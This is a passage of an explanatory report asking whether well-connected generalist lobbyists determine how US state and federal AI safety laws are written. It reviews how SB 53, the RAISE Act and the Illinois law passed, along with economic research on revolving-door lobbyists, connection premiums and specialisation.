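# Do well-connected generalist lobbyists decide how AI is regulated?

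## Lobbyists, AI safety laws and the question asked

Lobbying means trying to influence what a government does. It is a legal occupation in the United States, where organisations spent about $3.5 billion lobbying the federal government in 2012. That was roughly five times what interest groups gave to campaigns, according to *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013). In *Total Lobbying*, the political scientist Anthony Nownes uses "lobbyist" only for someone who lobbies on behalf of an organisation, which excludes a citizen who writes to a senator on their own behalf.

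Lobbyists now work on AI as well. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that imposes safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and two members of the House of Representatives have drafted a federal bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he blamed Congress's inaction on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. A more specific suspicion concerns lobbyists who have friends in the right offices and no special knowledge of AI, and who will work on whatever a client brings. This report asks whether they decide what AI laws contain.

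### What lobbyists do and who hires them

Lobbyists spend more than 40 percent of their working time following government, researching its proposals and monitoring other groups, according to Nownes (2013), cited in *Repeated Lobbying by Commercial Lobbyists and Special Interests* (Groll and Ellis, 2016).

*Modern Lobbying* (Groll and McKinley, 2015) draws on an eleven-month field study of federal lobbyists. The lobbyists mostly contacted legislators' staff by email, forwarding news that the staff would find useful and that often had nothing to do with a client. They also caught staff at hearings or asked them to coffee, and rarely raised a client's business there. They requested a formal meeting only when they had an "ask", a specific thing the office could reasonably do. Between asks, they offered policy reports, draft statutory language, political gossip, career advice for aides and campaign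 donations. They took care to make all of this look like gifts between friends, never like a trade. When a firm planned a campaign for a client, colleagues tended to work through a spreadsheet of the legislators they needed, checking who already knew whom.

Contract lobbyists work at outside firms and represent several clients, while in-house lobbyists work for the one organisation they represent. Groll and Ellis estimate that contract lobbyists make up over 60 percent of federal lobbyists, and say that in-house staff keep watch and call in the "hired guns" when action is needed.

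Some lobbyists are generalists, who take whatever issue the client has, while others specialise in one or a few subjects. In-house lobbyists can be generalists and contract lobbyists can be specialists. Nownes interviewed an in-house lobbyist for a state business association who handles taxes, health care, lawsuits and workers' compensation, and a contract lobbyist whose firm does little except win local approval for building projects. Groll and Ellis found that the average federal lobbying firm in 2012–13 had nine clients and worked in about six of the 79 subject categories on the federal form. They also cite research that found contract lobbyists more specialised than in-house ones. We can't infer much about individual lobbyists from a count by firm, and a category such as "Health Issues" is very wide.

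Many lobbyists used to work for the people they now lobby. *The Power of K Street*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, discusses this revolving door between government and lobbying jobs and the usual complaint that former aides sell their connections. Lobbyists reply that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure. Either could explain a high income, because people gain both connections and knowledge while working in a congressional office. One new lobbyist in the field study relied on old colleagues for help with an unfamiliar subject as well as for meetings.

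De Figueiredo and Richter report that companies and trade associations account for over 84 percent of interest groups' federal lobbying spending, while membership groups devoted to an issue or ideology account for about 2 percent. Only one publicly traded company in ten lobbies on its own behalf, and smaller ones tend to lobby through their trade association.

### What a federal report shows

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires federal lobbyists to register and to file a separate report for each client every quarter (U.S. Code, *Sec. 1604*). Each report names the client, the lobbyists on the account, the general subject and the specific issues. The U.S. House of Representatives tells filers that a bill number alone is not enough to identify a specific issue, and that they should add the bill's title and describe the sections that interest the client. The law firm Hogan Lovells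 explains that filers must also report the income received from each client, while an organisation that lobbies for itself reports its expenses instead. Active lobbyists and their firms also file a list of certain political contributions twice a year, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026).

Lobbyists don't have to name the legislators they approached, as de Figueiredo and Richter point out. The filings show how much a firm earned in a given quarter for work on an AI bill, but not whose offices its lobbyists visited. Researchers therefore have to infer a connection, meaning an existing tie between a lobbyist and a politician, from past employment in the politician's office or from campaign donations.

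Election spending is reported separately from lobbying. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. It reports to the Federal Election Commission, and its advertisements do not count as lobbying, even when its donors also employ lobbyists on the same issue.

### What an AI safety bill asks, and what preemption would do

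An AI safety bill requires developers of the most capable models to prevent or report severe harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of such models. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis for the final Senate vote, sets out its terms. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those that also earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, meaning events that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. They must publish a report on each new model before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat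 is imminent. They may not punish employees who report dangers. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. Companies write their own safety plans, and California does not license models or set a technical standard. Illinois went further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent outsider from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

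Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, or a state law overrides local ones. SB 53 preempts city and county rules on the developers it covers, as LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2025) notes. The larger fight is over federal preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the House draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and a safety group's complaint that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would override state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

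Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' closely matched laws already work as a national standard, since developers deploy the same models everywhere. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers put the three states at roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. If a federal law displaced these statutes, developers everywhere would be subject only to the federal law.

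### Where a private conversation can change a bill

SB 53 took the ordinary route through a state legislature. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored it, so outside organisations were involved from the start. Three Senate committees approved it in the spring of 2025, by 13–0, 13–0 and 6–0, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September and passed it a week later, 45–7. Because the text had changed, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the amended bill 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

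A lobbyist has chances to influence a bill all along that path. In committee, a handful of members decide for everyone else, and a chair can hold a bill back or make changes a condition of moving it. Late amendments offer another chance. Senators had eight days between the September text and their last vote on it. Unlike the roll call, the request that led to a reworded clause is usually not public.

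In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. Both chambers had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act when Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace its entire text with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Under a New York custom called the chapter amendment, the governor signs the original bill and legislators pass a second one with the agreed changes. Legislators used the negotiation to win back provisions that went beyond California's, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of those changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*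 (2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California law notes. Very few people took part in the negotiation, which happened long after the committee stage.

Congress works in much the same order, but far fewer bills get through, partly because most need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Members therefore attach smaller proposals to a must-pass package, a large bill that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the yearly defence authorisation. Party leaders and senior committee members settle the contents late, and everybody else votes on the whole package. A lobbyist who knows one of those negotiators might get a paragraph added or removed without a separate vote on it.

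Bills go to the president after Congress passes them, and a veto stands unless two-thirds of both chambers override it. After the November 2026 elections, Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any AI bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Drafters therefore have good reason to consult the White House before any vote.

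### Suppliers of information or sellers of access

Scholars disagree about what lobbyists provide to legislators. Legislators care about more issues than they have time or staff for. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists who bring research, political intelligence and draft text help legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies, and why think tanks with no money to donate still get access. It would also fit with how weak the evidence is that donations buy votes. One careful study of farm bills, which Hall and Deardorff cite, found that farm groups had raised their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990 to win votes.

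The lobbying profession likes this account. The Public Affairs Council's *Is the Public Warming Up to Lobbyists?* presented Groll and Ellis's paper as good news, quoting its line that citizens are better off with what looks like cronyism. Groll and Ellis are more guarded in their summary, where they write that close ties "may in certain circumstances" improve welfare. Their finding comes from a theoretical model, not from measurements of actual laws.

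Those who see lobbyists as sellers of access start from the same shortage of time and ask who gets the meeting. In the field study, congressional offices strongly preferred to meet constituents and supporters, and meetings often included thanks for past electoral help. Firms told prospective clients that they had the relationships a strategy needed, and contracts promised meetings with particular offices. On this view, the result can be unfair without bribery, because business buys most of the lobbying and also gets most of the attention.

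The two accounts overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. Legislators can't use information they don't read, and they are more likely to read an email from a friend. A subsidy can also do harm, because the side that can afford more lobbyists helps its allies in the legislature get more done, even if no one changes their mind. The accounts disagree about generalists. If legislators mainly want knowledge, a lobbyist who knows nothing about AI has little to offer them, and AI companies should hire specialists. But if the main obstacle is getting a meeting, a generalist with the right friends is enough.

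### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about lobbying often run three claims together:

- **Pay:** clients pay more for contacts than for expertise.
- **Laws:** contacts change what legislators enact.
- **AI:** contacts settle how governments regulate AI.

The claim about pay has the best data, because lobbyists must report their revenue. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists lose over 20 percent of their revenue when the politician they once worked for leaves Congress. This shows that clients pay for connections, but not what they get in return. A client may want early warning, the reassurance of having someone working on the issue, or to keep up with a rival. If both sides of a bill hire equally well-connected lobbyists, the lobbyists still earn their premium (the extra money that a trait such as a connection brings, other things equal), and the bill may come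 out as it would have anyway.

To show that lobbyists' contacts change laws, a researcher has to compare the law that passed with the one that would have passed without those contacts, which nobody observes. Checking whether lobbied legislators vote the lobbyist's way does not solve this, because lobbyists mostly visit people who already agree with them. Organisations also lobby hardest when the stakes are high, so heavy lobbying can accompany big changes in a law without causing them. De Figueiredo and Richter therefore warn readers to be critical of studies of lobbying's effectiveness.

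The claim about AI is even harder to establish. An average effect on tariffs or budget lines may not carry over to a subject that governors campaign on and newspapers follow closely, and influencing a clause is much less than controlling the outcome. SB 53 became law although eight business associations opposed it. Their lobbying may have failed, or lobbying may have succeeded a year earlier, when Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and its author came back with the narrower SB 53. New York's rewrite is just as ambiguous, since it could have come from a lobbyist's word to the governor or from a wish to match California.

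## What a lobbyist loses when a contact leaves office

People with federal government experience brought in 56 percent of private lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008, according to figures in Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012). That doesn't show whether clients were paying for contacts or knowledge, and asking lobbyists doesn't settle the question. In a 1989 survey study by Salisbury and colleagues, lobbyists rated their knowledge of policy and procedure above their personal ties, but they had reason to say so even if it wasn't true.

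### A departure as a test

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the value of knowledge from the value of contacts by tracking former aides' lobbying revenue when their old employer leaves Congress. A lobbyist knows as much about procedure, tax or health policy after a senator leaves as before. But the senator no longer votes or sits on committees, so a client who wanted access to that office has little reason to keep paying for it. Revenue should therefore drop when the senator leaves if clients pay for the contact, and hold steady if they pay only for knowledge.

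Blanes i Vidal and colleagues linked lobbyists to the politicians they had worked for and used LDA reports to track their revenue before and after those politicians left office. Former Senate aides lost 24 percent of their revenue on average, and the fall was immediate and lasting. In an earlier account of the research, revenue drops by more than 25 percent in the first half-year after the exit and recovers only a little over the next five half-years. Former aides also became less likely to work as lobbyists at all. If those who lost the most were the ones who quit, the revenue of those who stayed understates the loss.

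Three other things could produce a fall like this, but according to the paper's 2010 draft, excerpted on the blog *Random Charts* (2010), the results fit none of them. First, weak aides might end up working for weak politicians, so that both careers decline together. Revenue would then slide gradually in the years before the exit, but it drops in a single step. Second, a departing senator might hand out last favours, which would inflate revenue just before the exit and exaggerate the fall. Third, the lobbyist's failing business might somehow make the politician lose the seat.

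Elections could also explain part of the fall in revenue. Senators often lose their seats in years when their whole party does badly, which hurts every lobbyist with ties to the party. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues describe a 2010 working paper by Eggers, which found that lobbyists with Democratic ties take a larger share of all lobbying revenue when Democrats hold Congress and the White House. The best safeguard is a separate check on senators who left unexpectedly, for reasons specific to them. Clients could not prepare for those exits, and a party-wide swing is unlikely to have caused them. Revenue fell sharply in these cases too, according to the draft passage in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections*. There were few such exits, so the check is reassuring but not strong evidence by itself.

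A lobbyist loses more when the departing senator is more senior or holds more powerful committee seats. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clients buy general competence, since a lobbyist's competence doesn't depend on which senator leaves.

The evidence for former House aides is thinner, and the findings changed between drafts. An early version of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found a similar fall only if the representative had been senior or well placed on a committee. By 2010, the paper described the House effects as similar but weaker. Either way, former aides to an ordinary representative probably have much less to lose than former aides to a senior senator.

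### One lobbyist's revenue before and after

The published article puts the loss at about $182,000 a year for a lobbyist with median revenue, as Conversable Economist reports. If that is 24 percent of the lobbyist's revenue, it fell from about $758,000 a year to about $576,000 after the senator left. Press coverage at the time used draft figures, and HuffPost gave revenue of $740,000 and a loss of $177,000. When HuffPost put the finding to the retiring Senator Chris Dodd, he joked that he had better tell his staff not to go into lobbying, though at least 20 of them already had.

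These sums are contract revenue, not salaries. *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress* (McCrain 2020) explains that researchers usually credit each lobbyist with the full value of every contract they work on, so if five people share a $50,000 contract, each is credited with $50,000. The exit study also gives a weighted average of $349,000 a year per former congressional aide, which it describes as close to reported pay. A 24 percent loss on that figure would be about $84,000.

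The remaining $576,000, or 76 percent, could come from several sources, which the study does not separate. Some clients may value the lobbyist's sense of when a bill can still be amended, or knowledge of a subject such as drug pricing. Others may stay out of habit or because the lobbyist has a good reputation. But we can't treat the remaining revenue as payment for knowledge, because the exit removes only one contact, and someone who spent ten years on Capitol Hill has dozens.

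The lost 24 percent was payment for more than friendship. A former aide knows what the old boss cared about and how to frame a request to appeal to that person, and this knowledge becomes useless when the boss leaves. In *The contingent value of connections*, Strickland (2023) distinguishes this familiarity from policy expertise, which any lobbyist can acquire. The boss's exit therefore makes it possible to separate what a lobbyist can offer in one office from what he or she can offer anywhere.

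### The colleagues who stay behind

When a senator leaves office, some of the senator's other aides find jobs elsewhere in Congress, and the lobbyist still knows them. McCrain, a political scientist, set out to measure what those ties are worth in research published in a journal in 2018. He argues that the ties matter because staff do most of the daily work on legislation and largely control who gets heard.

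McCrain studied 2,524 former congressional staff who joined lobbying firms, using reports from 2000 to 2016. For each, he counted the former office colleagues who still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the new job, about 70 on average. A lobbyist with 58 more such colleagues than average (one standard deviation) brought in about $118,000 more revenue that year, other things equal. For a senior aide to a House Democrat with no Senate or committee experience, the difference was about $215,000, or 18 percent.

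Ties to staff could also be worth more than a tie to a senator. Each additional legislator's office where the lobbyist knew an aide was associated with about 2.5 percent more revenue. Eight such offices were worth about as much as having worked for a sitting senator, and twelve were worth over $60,000 a year more. When McCrain counted colleagues instead of offices and accounted for how senior the lobbyist had been as an aide, the direct tie to a senator no longer predicted revenue reliably.

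That result seems to conflict with the exit study, but McCrain compared different people in their first year of lobbying, while Blanes i Vidal and colleagues followed the same people over time, which better rules out differences in talent. When McCrain also followed the same people, he found an effect of similar size, but its p-value was 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that large about one time in nine. Researchers usually want that figure to be no more than one in twenty.

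The main difficulty with McCrain's comparison is that able, likeable aides make more friends and would probably earn more anyway. He tried to account for this by controlling for how fast each person's salary had grown in Congress, whether they had a graduate degree or executive branch experience, and how many offices they had worked in. The link between ties and revenue remained after each check, though McCrain concedes that ability itself can't be observed. His main models, which include ties, rank and experience, explain only about an eighth of the variation in new lobbyists' first-year revenue.

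One of McCrain's checks seems to bear directly on generalists. He borrowed a definition from Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi's study of whether lobbyists follow politicians or subjects, and counted people as specialists if at least a quarter of their revenue came from one issue area. Specialists brought in roughly a fifth as much revenue as comparable non-specialists. The definition may account for much of this gap, because it includes many people who simply have little business. A lobbyist with three clients in three different areas must earn at least a third of the total from one of them, and so counts as a specialist.

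### Former legislators in state capitals

Most AI safety laws so far have come from the states, where the evidence on contacts is different. Strickland (2020), in *The Declining Value of Revolving‐Door Lobbyists*, argued that former legislators' connections lose their value as new members replace old colleagues. Public Affairs Council's *Secrets of the ‘Revolving Door’* (2020) repeated this argument, warning lobbyists that an ex-legislator's value can fall sharply and quickly. But Strickland had counted how many former legislators registered as lobbyists, and he later acknowledged that he had not observed their value directly.

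In his 2023 study, which came closer, Strickland matched lists of legislators against lists of registered lobbyists for years around 1949, 1959, 1973, 1989 and 2009. Few states publish lobbyists' incomes in a usable form, so he compared numbers of clients instead. In five states with income data, former legislators earned more in total than other lobbyists but no more per client, which suggests the number of clients is a fair stand-in for income.

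Lobbyists who had been legislators had about 2.6 more clients on average than other lobbyists. In Strickland's first model, each additional percentage point of turnover among legislators reduced this gap by 0.09 clients, so a 40-point drop in turnover, which has happened in some states, would widen it by 3.6 clients. Turnover made no detectable difference to lobbyists who had never been legislators.

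The estimate is less reliable for California and New York, two of the three states with AI safety laws. In both states, and in New Jersey, lobbying firms register as well as individuals, and the records seem to credit everyone at a firm with all of its clients. When Strickland excluded California, New York and New Jersey, the effect fell to 0.04 clients per point, or 1.6 clients for the same 40-point drop. This estimate avoids the records problem but doesn't directly measure the effect in California or New York.

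Other differences could also keep the 24 percent figure from applying to a state capital. The exit study followed former aides, while Strickland followed former legislators because no usable lists of state legislative staff exist. State legislatures also differ enormously in how many staff they employ, and Strickland found that turnover hurt former legislators more where there were many staff. He suggests that clients there can hire a former aide instead, while in a legislature with 50 or so staff an ex-member remains one of the few insiders for hire. The length of the legislative session and changes in party control did not alter the effect.

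California's legislature might resemble Congress more than most legislatures do, since McCrain describes it as the closest match in the world in how it staffs members' offices. But California has term limits and Congress does not, which limits how long any contact in Sacramento can last. In New York, the governor had the decisive say over the final text of the RAISE Act, and by then a lobbyist's old friends in the Assembly may have counted for little.

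High turnover may also make lobbyists as a group more powerful. Earlier research on term limits has argued that new legislators know less about policy and depend more on outsiders to explain it. Strickland points out that all lobbyists can gain from their expertise while former legislators lose their special ties. On a technical subject like AI, a specialist might do better than a well-connected generalist in a legislature full of newcomers.

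Because contacts lose value over time, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues thought that "cooling-off" periods, which ban former officials from lobbying for a while, could make lobbying a much less attractive career. Strickland reports that in the states, each additional year of waiting is associated with about three fewer former legislators registering as lobbyists. Those who do register have no discernibly smaller advantage in clients. He suspects that some lobby during the ban without registering, which would keep them out of his data.

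### Whether lost revenue means lost influence

Clients may value a contact for reasons other than influence, such as early warning of a committee's plans. McCrain notes that firms can also advertise a lobbyist's famous former employer when competing for a contract.

The pattern of losses gives some reason to think that clients aren't simply fooled. They pay more for ties to powerful senators, and they don't return to the lobbyist in the three years after the senator leaves. But a senator's seniority and committee seats are public, so clients who had no idea whether the contact was useful would also pay more for those ties. Strickland cites the political scientist Lee Drutman's argument that clients know less than their lobbyists do about politics, including about the lobbyists' own connections. A senator's departure is one of the few changes in a lobbyist's contacts that every client can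 see.

Even if the contact did bring influence, the client may lose little of it when the senator leaves. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues expect clients to move their money to lobbyists who still have a friend in office. An AI company whose lobbyist loses a senator can hire a former aide to another senator. The lobbyist would be $182,000 a year worse off, but the company's access to the Senate might hardly change. How much a substitute would cost, and whether the company could find one in time for a particular bill, would depend on how many people know the legislators who matter on that bill.

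Strickland doesn't know whether former legislators in high-turnover states only lose well-paying clients or are also ignored. In *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying*, McKay and Lazarus (2023) study earmarks rather than income. Earmarks are items in spending laws that direct money to a particular project or recipient, and the study uses them to test whether hiring a former official brings a client more than ordinary lobbying does.

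## Whether lobbyists follow politicians or subjects

A lobbyist's contact can become less useful even if the politician stays in Congress. If a representative leaves the House Agriculture Committee for Armed Services, a lobbyist who knows farming will probably keep working on farm bills and get to know whoever takes the empty seat. But a lobbyist whose main asset is friendship with the representative has good reason to look for defence clients.

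*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) looks for this behaviour among about 37,000 people who lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2008. It also estimates how much more clients paid for lobbyists with connections or a speciality. The study covers nearly everyone who registered, including generalists, while the research on departing senators covered only former aides.

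### Using donations to find connections

The economists used LDA reports to follow each lobbyist from year to year. About 42 percent of the 37,000 lobbyists worked in-house. An online directory listed about 14,000 of the lobbyists. Of these, 11 percent had been congressional aides and just over 1 percent had been members of Congress.

The economists counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to that politician's campaign during a given two-year Congress. About 12,500 lobbyists made such donations over the decade, and the median donation was $500. A sum that small is unlikely to buy much by itself. Bertrand and colleagues treat it as a sign of an existing relationship.

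Donations miss about half of the known close ties between lobbyists and politicians. Among 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, 39 percent had donated to that relative. The *New York Times* had listed 21 lobbyists and consultants close to the Republican leader John Boehner, and donations picked up 52 percent of those ties. They also picked up 40.5 percent of the pairs of aides and former bosses that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had studied. These rates are still far above chance, because the average donor gave to no more than about 11 of nearly 800 politicians over the decade.

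Lobbyists might also donate out of calculation more than friendship, so the economists checked whether they gave more to politicians who had won a better committee seat or a chairmanship, and found no consistent sign of it. Former aides also didn't concentrate their donations on old bosses who were in tight races.

Later research casts some doubt on the idea that donations only reflect old ties. Liu (2021), in *How Revolving-Door Lobbyists Win in Interest Group Politics*, used reports in which people who lobby Washington for foreign clients must disclose their contacts with officials and their donations. Former members of Congress tied their donations to requests for access more closely than other lobbyists did, and their donations did more to get those requests granted. Some lobbyists, then, apparently donate to gain access, though former members are a tiny share of the profession and the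 pattern was weaker among other lobbyists. Kim and colleagues, in *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, found something similar for companies. A politician who had received a company's donation was 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to be involved in the bills that the company later lobbied on. However, these donations came from the clients, and Bertrand and colleagues expected clients' donations to be more strategic than lobbyists' own.

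### Counting someone as a specialist

To measure specialisation, the economists used the 76 subject headings that lobbyists could tick on the federal form. They split each report's fee equally among the lobbyists it named, and then equally among its subjects. If three lobbyists shared a $120,000 report that covered health and taxes, each was credited with $20,000 of health work and $20,000 of tax work. The economists added up these amounts for each person and calculated a Herfindahl index, which economists also use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

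HHI = Σ (Vᵢ / V)²

Here Vᵢ is the lobbyist's total for subject i, and V is the lobbyist's total for all subjects. A lobbyist with $200,000 from one subject and $100,000 from each of two others has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the score is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Someone who works on a single subject scores 1, and someone who spreads the work evenly over all 76 scores about 0.013. The average was 0.34, so the lobbyist with three subjects is fairly typical.

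The economists also used the one-quarter rule that McCrain later borrowed. Specialists earned at least a quarter of their fees from the same subject in every active year, while generalists never earned more than a quarter from any subject. About a quarter of lobbyists met each definition, and the other half met neither. The table applies the specialist rule to five lobbyists who each bring in $400,000 a year from the same mix of subjects.

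| Fees by subject (thousands of dollars) | HHI | Largest share | Specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.000 | 100% | Yes |
| 200, 100, 100 | 0.375 | 50% | Yes |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.250 | 25% | Yes |
| 100, and six subjects at 50 | 0.156 | 25% | Yes |
| Eight subjects at 50 | 0.125 | 12.5% | No |

A lobbyist who works on seven subjects can therefore count as a specialist. A lobbyist who splits their work equally among four subjects meets both definitions, since a quarter is both "at least a quarter" and "no more than a quarter". When specialists and non-specialists differ only slightly, this loose rule may be one reason.

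Bertrand and colleagues point out that the rule for identifying specialists can err in both directions. Lobbyists listed on the same report may divide its subjects between them, which would make each one look broader than they are. Those with few reports can look like specialists by accident, as they could in McCrain's study. The rule does produce one believable pattern. Lobbyists with ties to either party were about five percentage points less likely to be specialists, at least among those active for four years or more.

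### Taking up a friend's new subject

The economists matched each congressional committee to the subjects on the form. The House Appropriations Committee has only one, the federal budget, while Energy and Commerce has 28, from telecommunications to sport. They then compared every lobbyist with every legislator. In the Congress of 2003–04, there was an 11.5 percent chance that a randomly chosen lobbyist had worked on all of a randomly chosen legislator's subjects. The chance was 2.9 percentage points, or about a quarter, higher if the lobbyist had donated to the legislator.

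This overlap might arise because lobbyists take up the subjects that their friends in Congress handle, or because they donate to whoever handles the subjects they already know. To tell which, the economists looked at legislators who joined a new committee between one Congress and the next, and counted the subjects that were new to both the legislator and the lobbyist. A farm specialist who donates only to reach the Agriculture Committee has no reason to start lobbying on defence when one of its members joins a defence committee.

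On average, every 100 pairs of lobbyists and legislators had 16 new subjects in common. The number was between 17 and 77 percent higher if the lobbyist had donated to the legislator before the move, depending on what else the economists allowed for. After allowing for lobbyists who often take on new work and legislators who join committees that cover many subjects, the economists found about 3 extra shared subjects for every 100 pairs with a donation. That is a large effect relative to the average, but most ties still don't lead a lobbyist into a new subject when the legislator moves. Donors typically have ties to several politicians, though, and a move by any one of them can lead the donor into a new subject.

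A lobbyist who heard about a committee move in advance could donate to the politician first and then appear to be following an old friend. The economists therefore repeated the test, counting a lobbyist and a politician as connected only if the lobbyist had donated to the politician in every Congress, up to the move, in which the data covered them both. The result hardly changed. They also found that lobbyists who had donated to newly elected members during the campaign took up those members' committee subjects after the election. When they donated, these lobbyists could not have been sure which committees the winners would join.

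The economists found that lobbyists followed politicians of their own party but not those of the opposite party. Non-specialists also followed more than specialists, according to Bertrand and colleagues' online appendix. In one comparison, a donation was associated with 14 extra shared subjects per 100 pairs for non-specialists and 8 for specialists. Much of this gap seems to arise because non-specialists pick up more new subjects anyway. After allowing for each lobbyist's own habits, the figures fell to 3 and 2.

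Non-specialists from a politician's own party behave most like followers of that politician. They made up 59 percent of the lobbyists connected to the average politician.

Surprisingly, former aides to a legislator were no more likely than other lobbyists to work on that legislator's subjects. But former aides who still donated to their old boss shared more subjects with the legislator than those who didn't. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that some of the old ties had lapsed. If so, a recent donation may be better evidence of a working relationship than past employment.

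A lobbyist who follows a politician to a new subject may still understand it. A legislator who has just joined an unfamiliar committee needs help, and might ask a trusted lobbyist to learn the material too. The test shows how lobbyists choose their subjects, but not how well they understand them.

### Contacts in the other party

The economists then looked for evidence that politicians use lobbyists for information. They drew on economic models of advice, including one that Vijay Krishna and John Morgan published in 2001. In these models, a legislator hears from lobbyists who know more than the legislator but have their own interests. If two lobbyists both want a rule loosened, both have a reason to exaggerate its costs, and the legislator can't tell by how much. If one wants it loosened and the other wants it tightened, neither can exaggerate as freely, because the legislator can compare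 their accounts. A legislator who wants to learn should therefore stay in touch with some lobbyists from the other side, especially those who know the subject.

This is roughly what the economists found. Among the non-specialists connected to a politician, 17 percent belonged to the other party. Among specialists, the share was about 9 points higher. The gap ranged from 7 to 12 points across the five Congresses they studied. It was larger for Democratic politicians (15 points) than for Republican ones (5 points), because Republicans had more contacts among non-specialists from the other party. For politicians of either party, about 27 percent of the connected specialists came from the other party.

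Bertrand and colleagues argue that a simple trade of favours wouldn't produce this pattern. Favours should be cheaper to buy from a politician who already agrees with the lobbyist, and it isn't clear why this would be any different for specialists. They conclude that politicians are more willing to listen to a lobbyist from the other party who has expertise.

The weak point is that lobbyists decide whom to donate to. A dairy specialist has to deal with everyone on the Agriculture Committee, including members of the other party, and might donate to all of them even if none wants advice. A generalist can keep working with the same allies and change subjects when they do. Specialists would then have more contacts in the other party even if politicians learned nothing from them. The finding fits the idea that lobbyists supply information but doesn't rule out other explanations. Opposite-party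 specialists also made up only a small share, under 8 percent, of the lobbyists connected to the average politician.

### What clients pay extra for

The economists examined about 191,000 reports from contract lobbyists to find out what clients value. They compared reports from the same year that covered the same subjects and named the same number of lobbyists. A report was worth 3 to 5 percent more if the team included a specialist in one of the report's subjects, and 8 to 10 percent more if someone on the team had a connection to a politician who worked on one of them.

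The average report was worth $63,200, so a relevant connection added about $5,100 to $6,300 and a relevant specialist about $1,900 to $3,200. Bertrand and colleagues estimate that a connection is worth more than $116,000 a year, assuming that a lobbyist works on at least 23 reports a year and has a useful connection for each. The average lobbyist in their data, including in-house staff, appeared on only about five. The whole team also earns the premium on each report, so one lobbyist doesn't necessarily keep it.

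Experience in the White House carried the largest premium. A team made up entirely of people who had worked there could expect about 20 percent more per report, compared with 12 percent for a team of former members of Congress.

These comparisons can't show which member of a team the client was paying for, so the economists turned to 3,926 contract lobbyists who had been active for at least six years and had worked in different teams. If reports tend to be worth more when a lobbyist is named on them, that lobbyist probably adds value. By this measure, more specialized lobbyists, those with higher Herfindahl scores, brought in slightly less. Going from four equal subjects (0.25) to the mix of 200, 100 and 100 (0.375) was associated with a drop of nearly 3 percent. Lobbyists who typically donated to five or more politicians in a Congress brought in roughly 6 to 10 percent more.

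The two sets of results are compatible. Specialists may earn more on reports in their own subject and less on others, which would produce a premium on matching reports but none on average. The economists also tested whether expertise earned a premium only when combined with connections, as it might if contacts secured meetings and knowledge made them worthwhile. They found no evidence that it did.

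Another possible explanation for the connection premium is that successful lobbyists have more money to donate, so donations that look like a sign of connections could instead result from high income. The research on departing senators is less exposed to this problem because the lobbyist's own career doesn't cause the senator to leave, and revenue still falls by 24 percent. Since this finding agrees with the donation results, it is more likely that connections themselves are valuable.

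### Parties in power and busy subjects

If clients pay for access, lobbyists' fees should rise when their friends gain power. In 2005, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, lobbyists with Republican ties brought in up to 30 percent more than those with Democratic ties. The gap appeared within the vast majority of subjects, so it can't be explained by Republican lobbyists working on more expensive ones.

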